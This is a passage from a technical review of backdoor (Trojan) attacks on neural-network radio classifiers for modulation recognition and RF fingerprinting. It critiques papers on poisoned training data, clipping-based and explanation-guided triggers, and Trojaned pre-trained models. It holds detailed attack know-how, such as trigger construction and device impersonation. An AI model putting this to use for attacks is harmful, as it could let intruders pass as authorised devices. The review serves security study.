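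With the squared-error penalty, the NMSE was 0.011 to 0.012 for modulations (a trigger-to-signal ratio of about −19 dB) and 0.0011 to 0.0024 for transmitters (−30 to −26 dB). The journal version's results table lists 0.011 for one transmitter trigger, but its graph and the 2023 paper both give 0.0011.

Without the penalty, the NMSE rose to 0.8–0.9 for modulations and 1.6–1.8 for transmitters. The starting trigger would have an NMSE of about 0.1, because it adds noise as strong as the signal to a tenth of the samples, so the optimisation made the trigger roughly 8 to 18 times more powerful. The extra power made almost no difference to the success rate, which was above 99% with or without the penalty.

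Zhao, Tang and colleagues count a trigger as stealthy if its NMSE is below 1. This limit is generous because at an NMSE of 1 the trigger is as powerful as the signal that carries it. The 2019 attack rotates the signal, and a rotation by θ has an NMSE of 2 − 2 cos θ, so every rotation of less than 60 degrees counts as stealthy. A 6-degree rotation has an NMSE of 0.011, the same as the optimised modulation trigger, so the measure does not support the claim that rotation is easier to see.

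One reason is that the NMSE averages over the whole segment, regardless of where the change occurs. The modulation trigger occupies a tenth of the samples, so an average change of 1.1% of the signal's power means a change of about 11% in those samples. If an attacker changed one sample in 128 by as much as the signal's own power, the NMSE would be only 0.008, although the altered point might stand out in a plot. The three placements also have almost the same NMSE for modulations, even though Zhao, Tang and colleagues expected them to differ in visibility.

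At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the optimised modulation trigger has about eleven times the power of the noise, so it could be quite visible to someone who knows where the constellation points should be. At 10 dB, the noise would have about nine times the power of the trigger. That would make the trigger harder for a person to see and might also make it harder for the network to detect, although the network can combine evidence from about a hundred altered samples. The tests at 30 dB do not show which effect would matter more.

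### A version that leaves the labels unchanged

Tang and colleagues also describe a clean-label attack, which they believe is the first on radio signals. That claim is doubtful, because the hidden attack that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 also left the labels correct. However, Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the labels but still runs the training and can rewrite the loss, which Huang and colleagues' attacker cannot do.

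For the altered segments, the attacker replaces the usual loss with its reciprocal:

L_P = Σ 1 / L(f(x_k + δ), y_k),

where y_k is the original label. This quantity is small when the network gets the original label wrong, so training pushes triggered signals away from their correct class.

During training, the attacker also adds a second perturbation, η, to the whole segment. The algorithm adjusts η to make the network give every class the same probability, which hides the ordinary features of the signal and makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. Each value of η can be at most a thousandth of the average standard deviation of I and Q.

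The attack success rate was 99.54% to 100% for modulations and 99.80% to 100% for transmitters, averaged over three randomly chosen target labels. The trigger had to be much stronger than in the attack with changed labels. Its NMSE was 0.084 to 0.091 for modulations, nearly eight times higher, and 0.062 to 0.069 for transmitters, about 30 to 56 times higher. With the squared-error penalty but without η, the trigger needed an NMSE of nearly 0.3 for modulations, and the success rate fell to about 96%.

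The published equations reward the network for changing its output from the original label, but neither the loss nor the pseudocode contains the target label. That would be enough if there were only two classes, but there are 24, so something else must direct the triggered signals to the class that the attacker chose. The paper does not explain what.

It is also unclear how much the attacker gains by keeping the labels correct in this setting, because the developer receives only the finished model, not the altered data. Correct labels would help if someone else at the service inspected the data, but an inspector who also read the training code would find the inverted loss.

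### Random, orthogonal, wavelet and generated triggers

Four other attacks from 2023 and 2024 change the form of the trigger. Salmi and Bogucka summarise all four and class them as attacks that alter a dataset after reception.

*Random Location Poisoning Backdoor Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Networks* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses weak Gaussian noise to change the amplitude of samples at random locations. If the locations vary between signals, the network has to learn the change wherever it occurs. This could help an attacker who transmits the trigger from a distance and so cannot know at which sample the receiver will start a segment. A trigger with fixed positions, like the one that Zhao, Tang and colleagues trained, does not tolerate this uncertainty in timing.

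Vavilapalli, Baishya and colleagues (2024), in *Input Agnostic Trojan Attack for Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classification*, generate separate triggers for I and Q from two random vectors. They use Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to make the vectors independent. This standard procedure takes two vectors u and v and removes from v the part that points along u:

v′ = v − (u·v / u·u) u.

For example, if u = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0), then v′ = (0.5, −0.5) and u·v′ = 0. The I and Q patterns are then orthogonal, so neither is a scaled copy of the other. A rotation is much more constrained, because one angle determines the change to both streams. Salmi and Bogucka later used this attack and the 2019 rotation as comparisons in a simulated channel.

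The third attack hides the trigger in a transformed version of the signal. *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by how easy it is to tamper with openly collected datasets. A wavelet transform splits a signal into slow and fast changes and records when each occurs. The simplest kind replaces two neighbouring samples a and b with their average, (a + b)/2, and half their difference, (a − b)/2.

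If an attacker increases the second number by d and reverses the transform, the two samples become a + d and b − d. Their average is unchanged, so the signal's slower movements look the same and the trigger exists only in the fine detail. Salmi and Bogucka describe the attack as clean-label, meaning that the labels are correct. Much of the noise is also in the fine detail, which helps hide the trigger but could make it fragile if the attacker had to transmit it.

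*AT-GAN* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) produces the trigger with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates examples, a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. According to Salmi and Bogucka, the method tailors different triggers to different radio applications. Zhao, Tang and colleagues also adapt the trigger to the task, but obtain one fixed list of values for each trained model.

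A generator could compute a new trigger for every signal. This would be practical for malware in a receiver, which has access to the samples. It would also be possible for an attacker who generates the signal and knows it in advance. An attacker adding a trigger to someone else's transmission would have to predict the signal or react to it almost instantly.

Work from 2025 and 2026 relies less on editing a finished dataset. Examples include Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier attack and the attack on pre-trained models that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Unveiling the Threat*.

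## Triggers created in the transmitter

In two papers posted in March 2026, Salmi and Bogucka describe attacks that create the trigger in the transmitter. One attack, which they first presented at a conference in 2025, relies on clipping in the power amplifier. The other adds a short computed waveform, whose position is chosen using a method for explaining neural networks. Both papers report only simulations.

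### Pushing samples over the clipping threshold

Both attacks use OFDM signals, which spread the data over many narrow carriers called subcarriers. The amplifier study has 128 of them, and sample n of a transmitted symbol is

s[n] = Σ_k U[k] e^(j2πkn/128),

where U[k] is the constellation point on subcarrier k. The subcarriers usually cancel in part, but when many of them line up they produce a high peak. An amplifier has a maximum output and cannot reproduce the highest peaks. Salmi and Bogucka model this as clipping at a threshold A. Samples with an amplitude below A pass unchanged, and larger ones come out with amplitude A and their original phase.

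They set A at 3 dB above the signal's root-mean-square amplitude, or 1.41 times that amplitude. A sum of 128 subcarriers behaves much like Gaussian noise, so about 14% of the samples would exceed the threshold even without an attack. The attacker works on the samples just below it, with amplitudes between 0.9A and A. These make up about 6% of the total, or ten in a symbol of 160 samples (128 plus a 32-sample cyclic prefix, a copy of the symbol's end that absorbs echoes). To each of them the attacker adds

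ξ = A − |c| + ε,

where |c| is the sample's amplitude and ε is a small positive number. A sample at 0.95A, for example, gains 0.05A + ε, and the amplifier clips it to A. Without the attack it would have come out at 0.95A. The trigger is the difference between the two outputs, here 0.05A.

The amplifier contributes almost nothing to this difference. The attacker adds 0.05A + ε and the amplifier removes ε, so a perfectly linear amplifier would send nearly the same trigger. The trigger in this model can therefore hardly be called an amplifier distortion, although a real amplifier, which compresses the signal gradually, would change it more.

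Changing a few samples affects every subcarrier because the receiver recovers the subcarriers with a Fourier transform, which computes each one from all 128 samples. If one sample changes by d, every subcarrier moves by d/128, each at a different angle. Engineers also describe the effect of clipping as intermodulation, in which a nonlinear amplifier mixes two frequencies f₁ and f₂ and produces new ones, such as 2f₁ − f₂. Because OFDM subcarriers are evenly spaced, many of these new frequencies fall on other subcarriers. The result looks like the ordinary distortion of an overdriven amplifier, which helps disguise the attack.

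Salmi and Bogucka write that intermodulation also spreads the trigger to other samples. But their clipping formula treats each sample separately, so in their model only echoes in the channel could spread it.

### Estimating the trigger with a second network

For training, the simulation sends ordinary and altered symbols through the clipping amplifier and a fading channel that adds a random phase. The receiver then tries to cancel the clipping distortion. Such cancellation methods usually start by estimating the transmitted data, which requires knowing the modulation, so it is odd to use one before a modulation classifier. The eleven classes come from the 2016 RadioML set and include three analogue schemes, but the paper does not explain how an analogue scheme would modulate an OFDM subcarrier.

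Salmi and Bogucka assume that the attacker does not know exactly what the amplifier does to the altered samples. The attacker therefore feeds signals into the amplifier, records the outputs and trains a convolutional network g to imitate it. Running the same symbol through g with and without the added amounts gives an estimate of the trigger,

ξ̂ = g(c*) − g(c),

where c is the original symbol and c* the altered one. An attacker who controls the transmitter would not need this estimate. They could push the samples over the threshold again and let the amplifier clip them. The estimate is useful mainly to someone who wants to add the trigger to another transmitter's signal.

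When the amplifier attack altered 5% of the 10,000 training symbols, its success rate was about 95% at an SNR of 8 dB. To reach the same rate, the 2019 rotation had to alter 12% of the symbols, and the trigger made from orthogonal vectors had to alter 15%. With 5% altered, the amplifier attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, while the rates of the two earlier attacks fell below 80% and 70% at low SNRs. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of that of a model trained on unaltered data.

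### A physical trigger in training, an added one in the test

Salmi and Bogucka call this the first physical backdoor attack on modulation classification. The description fits the training stage, at least in simulation, because the altered symbols pass through a model of the amplifier and the channel. The test is different. It forms each triggered signal as

x* = x + ξ̂,

where x is the legitimate test signal. According to the paper, the attacker transmits ξ̂ at the same moment as someone else transmits x, and the two waves add up. If so, each wave would reach the receiver by its own path, and the receiver would pick up

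r = H_s x + H_a ξ̂ + n,

where H_s and H_a are the channels from the legitimate transmitter and from the attacker, and n is noise. The test equation has no H_a. The trigger arrives with no delay, no loss and no change of phase, and the paper relies here on its unsupported claim that fading does not affect triggers. The paper also uses the letter x for samples that have already passed through the channel and the distortion canceller. Read literally, the equation adds the trigger after both, which makes it an inserted trigger.

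The test also fails to reproduce amplifier clipping because it picks a trigger at random from those estimated for other symbols. Each trigger marks the places where its original symbol came close to the threshold, and those places are unrelated to the peaks of a different symbol. The network therefore receives a signal with a sparse pattern added to it, not a clipped signal. Salmi and Bogucka say one defence fails because additive patterns cannot approximate clipping distortions, yet the test uses an additive pattern.

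The results at low SNR are hard to reconcile with the size of the trigger. The paper gives no trigger-to-signal ratio, but its settings imply roughly −33 dB. At an SNR of −8 dB, the trigger would be more than 40 dB weaker than the noise. Combining all 160 samples of a symbol improves detection by at most 22 dB. Even an ideal detector that knew the exact pattern could catch 92% of the triggered signals only by flagging about 90% of the clean ones as well. (The published equation adds a real number to a complex sample, which, if taken literally, would also turn the peaks already above the threshold and make the trigger stronger. The ideal detector would still flag about 80% of the clean signals.)

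The simulated trigger may have been much stronger than the equations imply, or the Trojan model may give the target label to most very noisy signals, triggered or not. The 2019 experiment also left the second possibility open. The paper does not report how many untriggered signals received the target label, which would help to decide between these explanations.

### Choosing a time window with Shapley values

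In the other study, Salmi and Bogucka add the trigger to one short stretch of each symbol. Each symbol has 512 subcarriers and a 128-sample prefix, for a total of 640 samples. They divide these into 20 windows of 32 samples or 10 windows of 64, then estimate how much each window influences the classifier's score for the target label.

The estimate uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. There they divide a group's winnings among the players according to what each adds to the groups it could join. Here the windows are the players and the score for the target label is the winnings. The algorithm replaces a random selection of windows with windows from other signals, then computes the score twice, once with window l in place and once with l replaced too. The Shapley value of the window is the average difference over many random selections:

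φ_l = (1/R) Σ_r [f(signal with window l) − f(signal without window l)].

Suppose the target score is 0.30 with the window and 0.10 without it in one selection, and 0.25 and 0.20 in another. The differences, 0.20 and 0.05, average 0.125. The study uses R = 100 selections for each window and averages over 200 symbols per class. Half of the replacement windows come from the target class and half from the others. They are pieces of real signals, so the altered symbol keeps a normal power level, which it would not if silence replaced the window. The attacker chooses the window with the highest average, or the best two in case the channel changes.

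The algorithm first removes the overall phase of each window, because two windows may contain the same pattern at different angles and the calculation could otherwise favour one for its absolute phase. It finds the angle φ of the average of the window's complex samples and multiplies every sample by e^(−jφ). The average then lies on the positive I axis in every window, so windows can differ only in amplitudes and relative phases. The attacker later rotates the window back to its original angle for transmission.

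Salmi and Bogucka call the attack black-box because the attacker has the training data but doesn't know the network's design, weights or gradients. The Shapley calculation still needs more than four million pairs of network outputs with 20 windows and eleven classes. These can't come from the victim's network, because the victim trains it only after the poisoned signals have been collected. Presumably the attacker would train a substitute on the same data, but the paper doesn't describe one.

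The paper does not compare the chosen window with a randomly chosen one, so it is also unclear how much the choice matters. When the data are random, every part of an OFDM symbol has much the same statistics, so a preference for one window probably comes from the network more than from the signal.

### Building the trigger from the target class

The trigger itself combines two summaries of the target class. The class prototype μ is the median of all phase-normalised windows from target-class signals, computed separately at each sample position. Salmi and Bogucka use the median because a few unusual signals hardly move it. The other summary is the first principal component p, the direction in which those windows vary most. The trigger is

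t = α (λμ + (1 − λ)p) / ‖λμ + (1 − λ)p‖.

The weight λ sets the mixture, from the principal component alone at λ = 0 to the prototype alone at λ = 1. Dividing by the length removes the original scale, and α then sets the strength, between 15 and 24 dB below the root-mean-square level of the window. The trigger is built this way because a piece of waveform typical of the target class should already raise the score for that class, so the classifier has less to learn during training.

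The prototype probably doesn't capture anything typical of the class. With 512 subcarriers, the samples look much like Gaussian noise whatever modulation the subcarriers carry. After the phase step, the windows have almost nothing in common except that their averages lie on the positive I axis. Their median may therefore be little more than a small constant offset, almost the same for every class. A plot of the trigger would show whether this is so, but the paper doesn't include one.

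### Results in a simulated fading channel

The signal and trigger pass together through the amplifier and the channel. The amplifier follows the Rapp model, a standard formula for gradual compression, with its smoothness parameter set to 2. An input of amplitude A comes out at 0.84A, and raising the input from 0.9A to A raises the output by only about 0.05A. Such an amplifier would halve the largest changes in the clipping attack.

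The channel turns each symbol by a random phase κ between 0 and 360 degrees and adds two echoes:

y[n] = e^(jκ) (h₀s[n] + h₁s[n−2] + h₂s[n−4]) + w[n].

The three coefficients h are random complex numbers with Rayleigh-distributed magnitudes, a common model for channels with no clear line of sight between transmitter and receiver, and w is noise. The trigger therefore reaches the classifier with an unknown phase, mixed with copies of itself delayed by two and four samples. Salmi and Bogucka say they computed their success rates from received signals, so they tested a transmitted trigger in simulation.

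They compared the attack with the random-location attack of Li and colleagues and the orthogonal-vector attack of Vavilapalli and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rates against a convolutional network.

| SNR | Random locations | Orthogonal vectors | Explanation-guided window |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
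| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

At −16 dB, the explanation-guided attack leads the orthogonal vectors by 27 percentage points, but at 16 dB the two do equally well. Salmi and Bogucka attribute the lead to the choice of window, which they say targets the most vulnerable part of the signal even in heavy noise. But the noise at −16 dB has 40 times the power of the signal and, inside the window, more than a thousand times the power of the strongest trigger, so ordinary classification errors probably account for a good part of the 68.7%. As in the amplifier study, the paper does not report how often untriggered signals receive the target label.

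Success rates were similar against a fully connected network and a recurrent one, which processes the samples in order. Salmi and Bogucka take this as evidence that the attack transfers between models. The result suggests that one trigger design can work against several kinds of network, provided the victim trains each one on the poisoned data.

### Why the two success rates differ

At 8 dB, the amplifier attack succeeds about 95% of the time and the explanation-guided attack 79.4%. The simulations differ in almost everything that could affect these figures.

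| | Amplifier trigger | Explanation-guided trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OFDM symbol | 128 subcarriers, 160 samples | 512 subcarriers, 640 samples |
| Data | 10,000 symbols | 100,000 examples, 80% for training |
| Position of the trigger | Near-threshold samples, different in each symbol | The same window in each symbol |
| Amplifier | Hard clipping | Gradual compression |
| Channel in training | Fading and random phase, number of paths not given | Random phase, three-tap Rayleigh fading |
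| Trigger in the test | Added directly to the test signal | Sent through the amplifier and channel with the signal |
| Reported poisoning ratio | 5% of symbols | About 4% of the samples in a signal |
| Success at 8 dB | About 95% | 79.4% |

The 5% poisoning ratio is a share of the training symbols, whereas the 4% is how much of a signal the attacker changes. Salmi and Bogucka calculate the 4% by dividing a window size of 20 by 512 samples, although 20 is the number of windows and they give the window size elsewhere as 32 or 64. They do not report the share of training symbols that carry the trigger.

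Both papers test the orthogonal-vector attack, which allows a rough comparison of how hard their simulations are. In the amplifier study, the attack's success rate fell below 70% at low SNRs, with tests going down to −8 dB. In the other study, it was only 46.9% at −4 dB. The second simulation therefore seems harder, though the poisoning may account for some of the difference. The second study's 79.4% is better evidence about transmitted triggers than the amplifier study's 95%, because its trigger had to pass through the channel during the test.

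The amplifier paper treats a success rate of 90% as enough to disrupt a classifier. It cites Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, who reported rates above 90% but did not propose 90% as a threshold. The explanation-guided attack falls short of this threshold at every SNR in the table. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a transmitter that escapes recognition 80% of the time could still be a serious problem.

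### Marking one's own signal or someone else's

The two tests also imply different attackers. In the explanation-guided study, the attacker adds the trigger to a signal they are about to send. In the amplifier study's test, the attacker adds it to somebody else's signal. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, made this distinction for adversarial examples. They used "self protect" for a transmitter that alters its own signal and "cover" for a separate device whose waveform meets the signal only at the receiver. They expected cover to be harder because the two devices are not synchronised, and left it for later work.

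A transmitter that marks its own signal sends x + t, and the receiver picks up

r = H_s (x + t) + n.

The channel still distorts the trigger, but it distorts the signal in the same way. A phase rotation of 70 degrees applies to both, and an echo delays both by the same amount. The attacker also knows the signal in advance and can place the trigger at the right sample. The main constraint is that the intended receiver must still be able to read the message. Flowers and colleagues therefore argue that bit errors should be the primary measure, since deceiving an eavesdropper is of limited use if the message is lost. Neither of Salmi and Bogucka's papers reports a bit error rate.

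A third party has to align the trigger with the transmitter's signal at a receiver they may never have seen. The amplifier trigger consists of changes at about ten particular samples, so a delay of a single sample would misplace them all. If the trigger arrived 180 degrees out of phase, it would subtract where it should add. The attacker would have to know the delay and phase of both paths to the receiver, and these change whenever anything moves.

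Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated a separate path of this kind for adversarial examples, assuming perfect timing. They attacked VT-CNN2, the type of network Salmi and Bogucka used for the amplifier trigger. When power was limited, perturbations computed without accounting for the path from the attacker to the receiver did not make the network misclassify signals, and a perturbation computed for one receiver did not work at another. These findings do not carry over directly to Trojans, because training can make a network respond to many versions of a trigger.

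A more recent simulation shows that training can do this for phase and, to some extent, timing. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026), two transmitters send encoded images to one receiver, whose network reconstructs and labels them. A third party sends a fixed random waveform of 100 complex values over the air. In both training and testing, the simulation multiplies this waveform by a separate random coefficient, so the waveform arrives with unpredictable phase and strength. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack still succeeded at a high rate over a broad range of trigger-to-signal ratios.

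Timing mattered much more. When the trigger's delay differed between training and testing, the success rate fell to nearly 10%, the rate of random guessing with ten classes. When Sagduyu and colleagues varied the delay during training over ranges of 5 and 10 positions, a trigger with a tenth of the signal's power kept 94.60% and 91.52% of the success rate it had with matching delays. Attackers may therefore not need precise timing if they vary the delay in the poisoned data. The evidence is indirect because the network classifies images, not radio signals. The attacker also changes labels during training, and a single coefficient cannot represent multipath.

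### No live radio test so far

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that sent a Trojan trigger through a real antenna to a classifier of modulations or individual transmitters. The explanation-guided attack comes closest, but its amplifier, channel and receiver are all simulated in software.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, tested an impersonation attack on RF fingerprinting, in which the attacker imitates the hardware flaws of a chosen Bluetooth device. They first fed the forged samples directly into the classifier, as most earlier studies had done, and then transmitted them by radio, both with and without a clear line of sight. When transmitted, the forged signal picks up the flaws of the attacker's own transmitter, the effects of a new channel and the flaws of the victim's receiver. They report that the attack remained highly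 effective. Their classifier contained no Trojan, so the experiment didn't measure how well a trigger would survive transmission, but the same setup would work for comparing direct injection and radio transmission of a Trojan trigger.

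## Trojans in classifiers that identify individual transmitters

The target label of a Trojan in an emitter classifier is a particular device, so the Trojan makes one transmitter pass as another, whereas in a modulation classifier it would disguise how a signal carries its data. If an access point uses an emitter classifier to decide which devices may connect, an outsider with the trigger could connect under an authorised device's identity.

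### Weak fingerprints and spectrograms

The differences between modulation schemes are about as large as the signal itself, because each scheme puts its constellation points in different places. An RF fingerprint is a much smaller distortion. If a transmitter's I circuit has 2% more gain than its Q circuit, ν in the formula s_d(t) = μ s(t) + ν s*(t) is about 0.01, so the unwanted mirror image has a ten-thousandth of the signal's power (−40 dB). A trigger 22 dB below the signal would have about 60 times the power of this distortion. This may explain why the trigger that Zhao, Tang and colleagues optimised for 16 transmitters had only a tenth to a fifth of the power, relative to the signal, of their modulation trigger.

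The network may also receive the signal in a different form. As Zhao and colleagues note in *Unveiling the Threat*, fingerprinting systems usually train only on the preamble, the fixed sequence at the start of a message, so that the network does not learn patterns specific to the protocol. Some systems also convert the samples into a spectrogram, which shows the signal's power at each time and frequency. To make one, the short-time Fourier transform selects a short stretch of the signal with a window w, computes its frequencies, moves the window by R samples and repeats. If the spectrogram keeps only squared magnitudes, its value for window m and frequency k is

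P[m, k] = |Σ_n w[n − mR] x[n] e^(−j2πkn/K)|²,

where K is the number of frequencies.

Rotating the whole signal by θ multiplies each of these sums by e^(jθ), which has a magnitude of one, so P stays the same. The rotation that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used in 2019 would therefore not affect a classifier that receives only such a spectrogram. A short pattern added to the samples changes P only in the windows that overlap it, where it usually spreads over many frequencies.

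### Choosing where to put the trigger

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, published in 2024 by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (a different team from Zhao, Tang and colleagues), describes an attacker who can alter a tenth of the training data but knows nothing about the victim's network. The attacker cannot optimise a trigger against the network without its gradients, so they train a surrogate, a small network with two convolutional layers, on the same tenth of the data and study which parts of the signal the surrogate relies on.

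The tool for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Each input has 256 I/Q samples, which the attacker divides into eight blocks of 32. LIME makes many copies of the signal, sets randomly chosen blocks to zero in each copy and records the surrogate's output for the target device. It then fits the formula

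g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w₈z₈,

where z_k is 1 if a copy keeps block k and 0 if the block is silent. The weights are those that minimise

Σ_i π_i (f_s(x_i) − g(z_i))².

Here f_s is the surrogate, x_i is an altered copy, and π_i is larger for copies that resemble the original. If silencing block 3 typically lowered the target device's score by 0.4 and silencing block 6 lowered it by 0.1, the weights w₃ and w₆ would be slightly below 0.4 and 0.1, because the attack uses Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and pushes the least useful ones to zero. The attacker averages the weights over all the target device's signals in the stolen tenth and puts the trigger in the block with the highest average.

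Zhao and colleagues assume that a block that matters to the surrogate also matters to the victim's network, because the fingerprint comes from the device, not the network. This assumption is plausible for preambles, where the same part of the waveform always falls in the same block. With random data, the most informative block could change from one signal to the next.

Silencing blocks may also distort the measurement. A network trained on complete signals was not trained on gaps, so part of a block's apparent importance could come from the gap itself. Salmi and Bogucka avoided this problem in their later attack by replacing windows with pieces of real signals.

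### Choosing the trigger's values

The attacker computes the trigger's values with an autoencoder. This consists of an encoder, which turns a signal into a set of features, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the signal from them. After training both on the stolen tenth, the attacker runs the target device's M signals through the encoder and averages the outputs:

e = (1/M) Σ_i f_e(x_i).

The trigger is t = e ⊙ p, where p is 1 in the chosen block and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. Zhao and colleagues reason that this trigger contains features of the target device's fingerprint, so the victim's network will naturally attribute the signal to that device.

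This reasoning has a gap, because only the decoder needs to use the encoder's features. If training happened to reverse the sign of every feature, the decoder could reverse it back and the reconstruction would be just as good. Nothing in the training makes the features resemble the target's I/Q samples. The victim's network probably learns this trigger as it would learn any other consistent pattern, from examples that carry both the pattern and the target label.

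The comparisons in the paper support this view. When the researchers put Gaussian noise in the block that LIME chose, the attack success rate against a convolutional network on the ORACLE dataset was 97.5%, compared with 97.9% for the autoencoder's trigger. Against a recurrent network, the noise did slightly better, with 97.8% compared with 97.1%. However, the autoencoder's trigger was the smallest of the four in the study and usually reduced clean accuracy less.

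It is harder to tell how much LIME contributed. Against the recurrent network, noise that imitated channel noise without targeting a particular block succeeded only 15.7% of the time, while a strong change to the first eight samples, which can be chosen without any analysis, succeeded 96.9% of the time. Concentrating the trigger in a few samples clearly helps against this network. The study did not test noise in a randomly chosen block, which would have shown whether LIME's choice of block also helps.

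### Results with Wi-Fi and LoRa devices

Zhao and colleagues used three public Wi-Fi datasets and their own recordings of ten transmitters that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio protocol for sensors. They altered 10% of the training data and always chose the first device as the target. The table gives their results for convolutional networks that receive either I/Q samples or spectrograms. In the accuracy columns, the first figure is for a network trained on unaltered data and the second is for the network with the Trojan.

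| Dataset | Devices | Clean accuracy, I/Q | Attack success rate, I/Q | Clean accuracy, spectrogram | Attack success rate, spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 16 | 93.9% → 87.6% | 97.9% | 87.9% → 87.3% | 93.8% |
| WiSig | 130 | 96.7% → 94.7% | 97.8% | 97.3% → 97.9% | 99.2% |
| CORES | 58 | 99.5% → 99.7% | 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% |

The researchers also tested the attack on a fully connected network, a recurrent network, and a dataset that combined all three Wi-Fi collections. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in 14 of the 16 combinations of network and Wi-Fi dataset. It also worked on LoRa I/Q samples, but the success rates of all four triggers fell on LoRa spectrograms.

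Ordinary errors cannot account for these rates, since a random guess among 130 devices would pick the target less than 1% of the time. The drop of six percentage points in clean accuracy on ORACLE could still reveal the Trojan if the victim knew what accuracy to expect.

At this poisoning ratio, counting the labels would also reveal the attack when there are many devices. If the 130 WiSig devices had equal shares of the data, each would account for about 0.8% of it. Giving another 10% of the data the first device's label would leave that device with roughly fifteen times as many examples as any other. With 16 devices, the target would have nearly three times as many examples as any other.

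The attacker in this study adds the trigger to stored samples, so it is an inserted trigger. The test signals come from the same datasets as the training signals, and so from devices the classifier was trained on. The success rates do not cover an intruder's own radio, whose fingerprint would be absent from the training data. The journal version, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a test of domain shift, a change of conditions between training and use.

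### A Trojan inside a pre-trained model

In 2025, the same group showed how to put a Trojan in a pre-trained model before the victim downloads it. The attacker starts from a clean model and a substitute dataset of unlabelled public signals. In the experiments, this dataset was a fifth the size of the original pre-training data and came from different devices than the victim's data. Zhao and colleagues explain that such data might suffice because the pre-trained model reduces the differences between datasets. In their plots, raw I/Q samples from two datasets were clearly separated, but the features the model extracted from them were much closer together. A change to how the model treats one dataset may therefore carry over to the other.

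The attacker adds triggers to 10% of the substitute signals. There are eight triggers, each 48 samples long. Four are random Gaussian patterns with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other four are the same patterns with opposite signs, so that each trigger t has a partner −t. The group expected opposite patterns to push the model's features in different directions. That expectation depends on the sign surviving, although a radio channel can change the phase of a trigger. A spectrogram weakens the contrast as well. If X and T are the Fourier transforms of the signal and the trigger in one window, then

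|X ± T|² = |X|² + |T|² ± 2 Re(X*T),

and the partners differ only in the last term.

The triggers are about 22 to 23 dB weaker than the signal and do little harm on their own. When the group added them to the input of a clean pre-trained model, the accuracy of the classifier built on it fell by 0.02 to 5.75 percentage points.

The attacker then decides what the model should output for each trigger. A pre-trained model outputs a list of numbers, its representation of the signal, and a later classifier uses this list to identify the device. The attacker picks eight fixed lists, e₁ to e₈. One contains only zeros and another only ones. The other six are cosine waves,

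e_j = ±(1 + (j − 1)/8) A cos(2πju),

where u runs from 0 to 1 along the list and A, set to 1, controls the size. Cosines that complete different whole numbers of cycles are orthogonal, so these lists point in unrelated directions. The factor in front also gives them different lengths.

Finally, the attacker retrains the model f into a Trojan version f_b by minimising

Σ ‖f_b(x) − f(x)‖² + Σ ‖f_b(x + t_j) − e_j‖².

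The first sum covers clean signals and keeps their representations close to those of the original model. The second covers triggered signals and pulls their representations towards the chosen lists, regardless of which device sent them.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the device

The victim downloads f_b and trains a classifier on top of it with clean, correctly labelled recordings. This classifier never receives e₁ to e₈ during training, but it has to assign every representation to some device. In the simplest case, it computes a score for each device as

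scores = W f_b(x) + b.

If trigger j makes f_b(x + t_j) equal to e_j, the scores are We_j + b for every signal x, so the later classifier always picks the same device. When e_j is the list of zeros, the scores reduce to b, and the classifier picks the device with the largest constant. The later classifier inherits the Trojan even though none of its own data was poisoned.

The attacker cannot calculate which device a trigger will produce, because the victim's training determines W and b after the attacker has published the model. Spreading the lists over many directions only makes the triggers more likely to lead to several different devices. The attacker would have to observe the finished system's responses to find out which ones. Eight triggers can reach at most eight devices, and a system may recognize 130, so the device the attacker wants might not be among them.

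This attack is weaker than the definition of a Trojan requires, because the attacker chooses the representation that a trigger produces but not the label. Such a trigger could stop a system from recognising legitimate devices, but it is less useful for impersonating a particular one.

### What the pre-trained attack achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested nine pre-trained models on five datasets. They measured the share of triggered signals that the classifier assigned to any wrong device, and how many different devices the eight triggers caused it to name. The ranges in the table cover the nine models.

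| Dataset | Protocol | Devices | Triggered signals assigned to a wrong device | Devices reached by eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | Wi-Fi | 16 | 90.8% to 93.8% | 2 to 8 |
| WiSig | Wi-Fi | 130 | 89.7% to 98.8% | 5 to 8 |
| CORES | Wi-Fi | 58 | 87.3% to 97.3% | 3 to 8 |
| NetSTAR | LoRa | 10 | 72.8% to 89.5% | 3 to 7 |
| The group's own recordings | LoRa | 10 | 89.4% to 90.8% | 3 to 5 |

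About half of the models with the Trojan matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of the originals, and most of the others lost less than one percentage point. The largest loss was about 5.5 points.

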